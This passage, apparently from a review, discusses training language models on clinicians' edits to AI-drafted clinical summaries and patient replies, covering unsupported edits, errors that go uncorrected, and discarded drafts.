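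The notes are private, so the researchers built a public substitute from 5,821 hospital stays. Three small models drafted summaries of each stay, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what the patient's doctor had written. After SFT on the edited drafts, the models' summaries shared more medical terms with the doctors' summaries. But their accuracy, judged against the patient's records on a five-point scale, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama-3.1-8B. This mismatch arises whenever an editor sees more information than the model does, and here it affects a large share of ordinary edits.

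Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 split each edit into its smallest separate changes, mark those that the records didn't support, and undo them before training. This kept most of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients, and in eight cases they found the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the one from the model trained on raw edits. When the model was trained on the filtered edits instead, its summary was at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine cases.

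It is harder to separate a personal habit from a preference that most clinicians share. The automatic labels agreed with clinicians in 78% of cases on whether the records supported an edit to a Gemma draft, but in only 52% on whether an edit was personal. The clinicians were unanimous on the second question only 64% of the time. Undoing the edits labelled personal also reduced the improvement in content, so some of them were probably useful.

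A single edited clinical note can contain many kinds of change. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected facts, added detail specific to their field, softened diagnoses that sounded too certain and reorganised conversational text. None of the three training signals distinguishes between these kinds of change.

### What users leave alone

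A user may leave a sentence unedited because it is good or because they missed a fault. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors.

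Suppose 70% of users miss an error and 30% correct it. SFT then trains on the error in 70% of cases, and the cost makes it look like a minor problem. DPO works better here because errors left in both versions mostly cancel out, and the remaining pairs all favour the correction. A minority of attentive users can therefore be enough for DPO, as long as few users introduce the same error.

Edits reveal nothing about a fault that nobody corrects, and omissions are the most likely to go uncorrected. A reader can see a wrong dose on the page but has to think of a missing warning unprompted. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, gives this as a reason omissions may be especially hard to find. It also cites evidence that review works well for other faults, cutting clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

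Users also leave faults they have noticed when fixing them isn't worth the trouble. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which suggests that doctors may need longer to edit a draft than to write the reply themselves. A doctor in a hurry will fix a wrong dose and leave awkward phrasing. The edited reply is then good enough to send, but it may be quite different from what the doctor would have liked.

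The draft can also change what people write. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI drafts are generally longer than clinicians' own replies. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a trial at one hospital system, physicians with access to drafts sent significantly longer replies. They may have kept text they would never have written, although the study suggests they may also have added personal touches. A model trained on these replies would learn to write long messages, even if physicians don't prefer them. Withholding the draft from a random share of users would show how much length it adds.

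When a draft is bad, people may discard it instead of editing it, which leaves no edit to learn from. In a Dutch hospital's trial, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from a blank reply instead of the draft for 390 of 919 messages. Of the 529 replies that started from the draft, only 227 kept more than a tenth of its text. A log of edited drafts would leave out the 390 discarded ones, which probably include many of the worst.

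Most of the other replies were close to complete rewrites. In one, the draft told a patient with norovirus to wait three weeks after the symptoms before sending a stool sample. The clinician sympathised, advised waiting four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high and wished the patient well. The extra week may be the most important change medically, but it makes up only a word or two of the difference between the texts.
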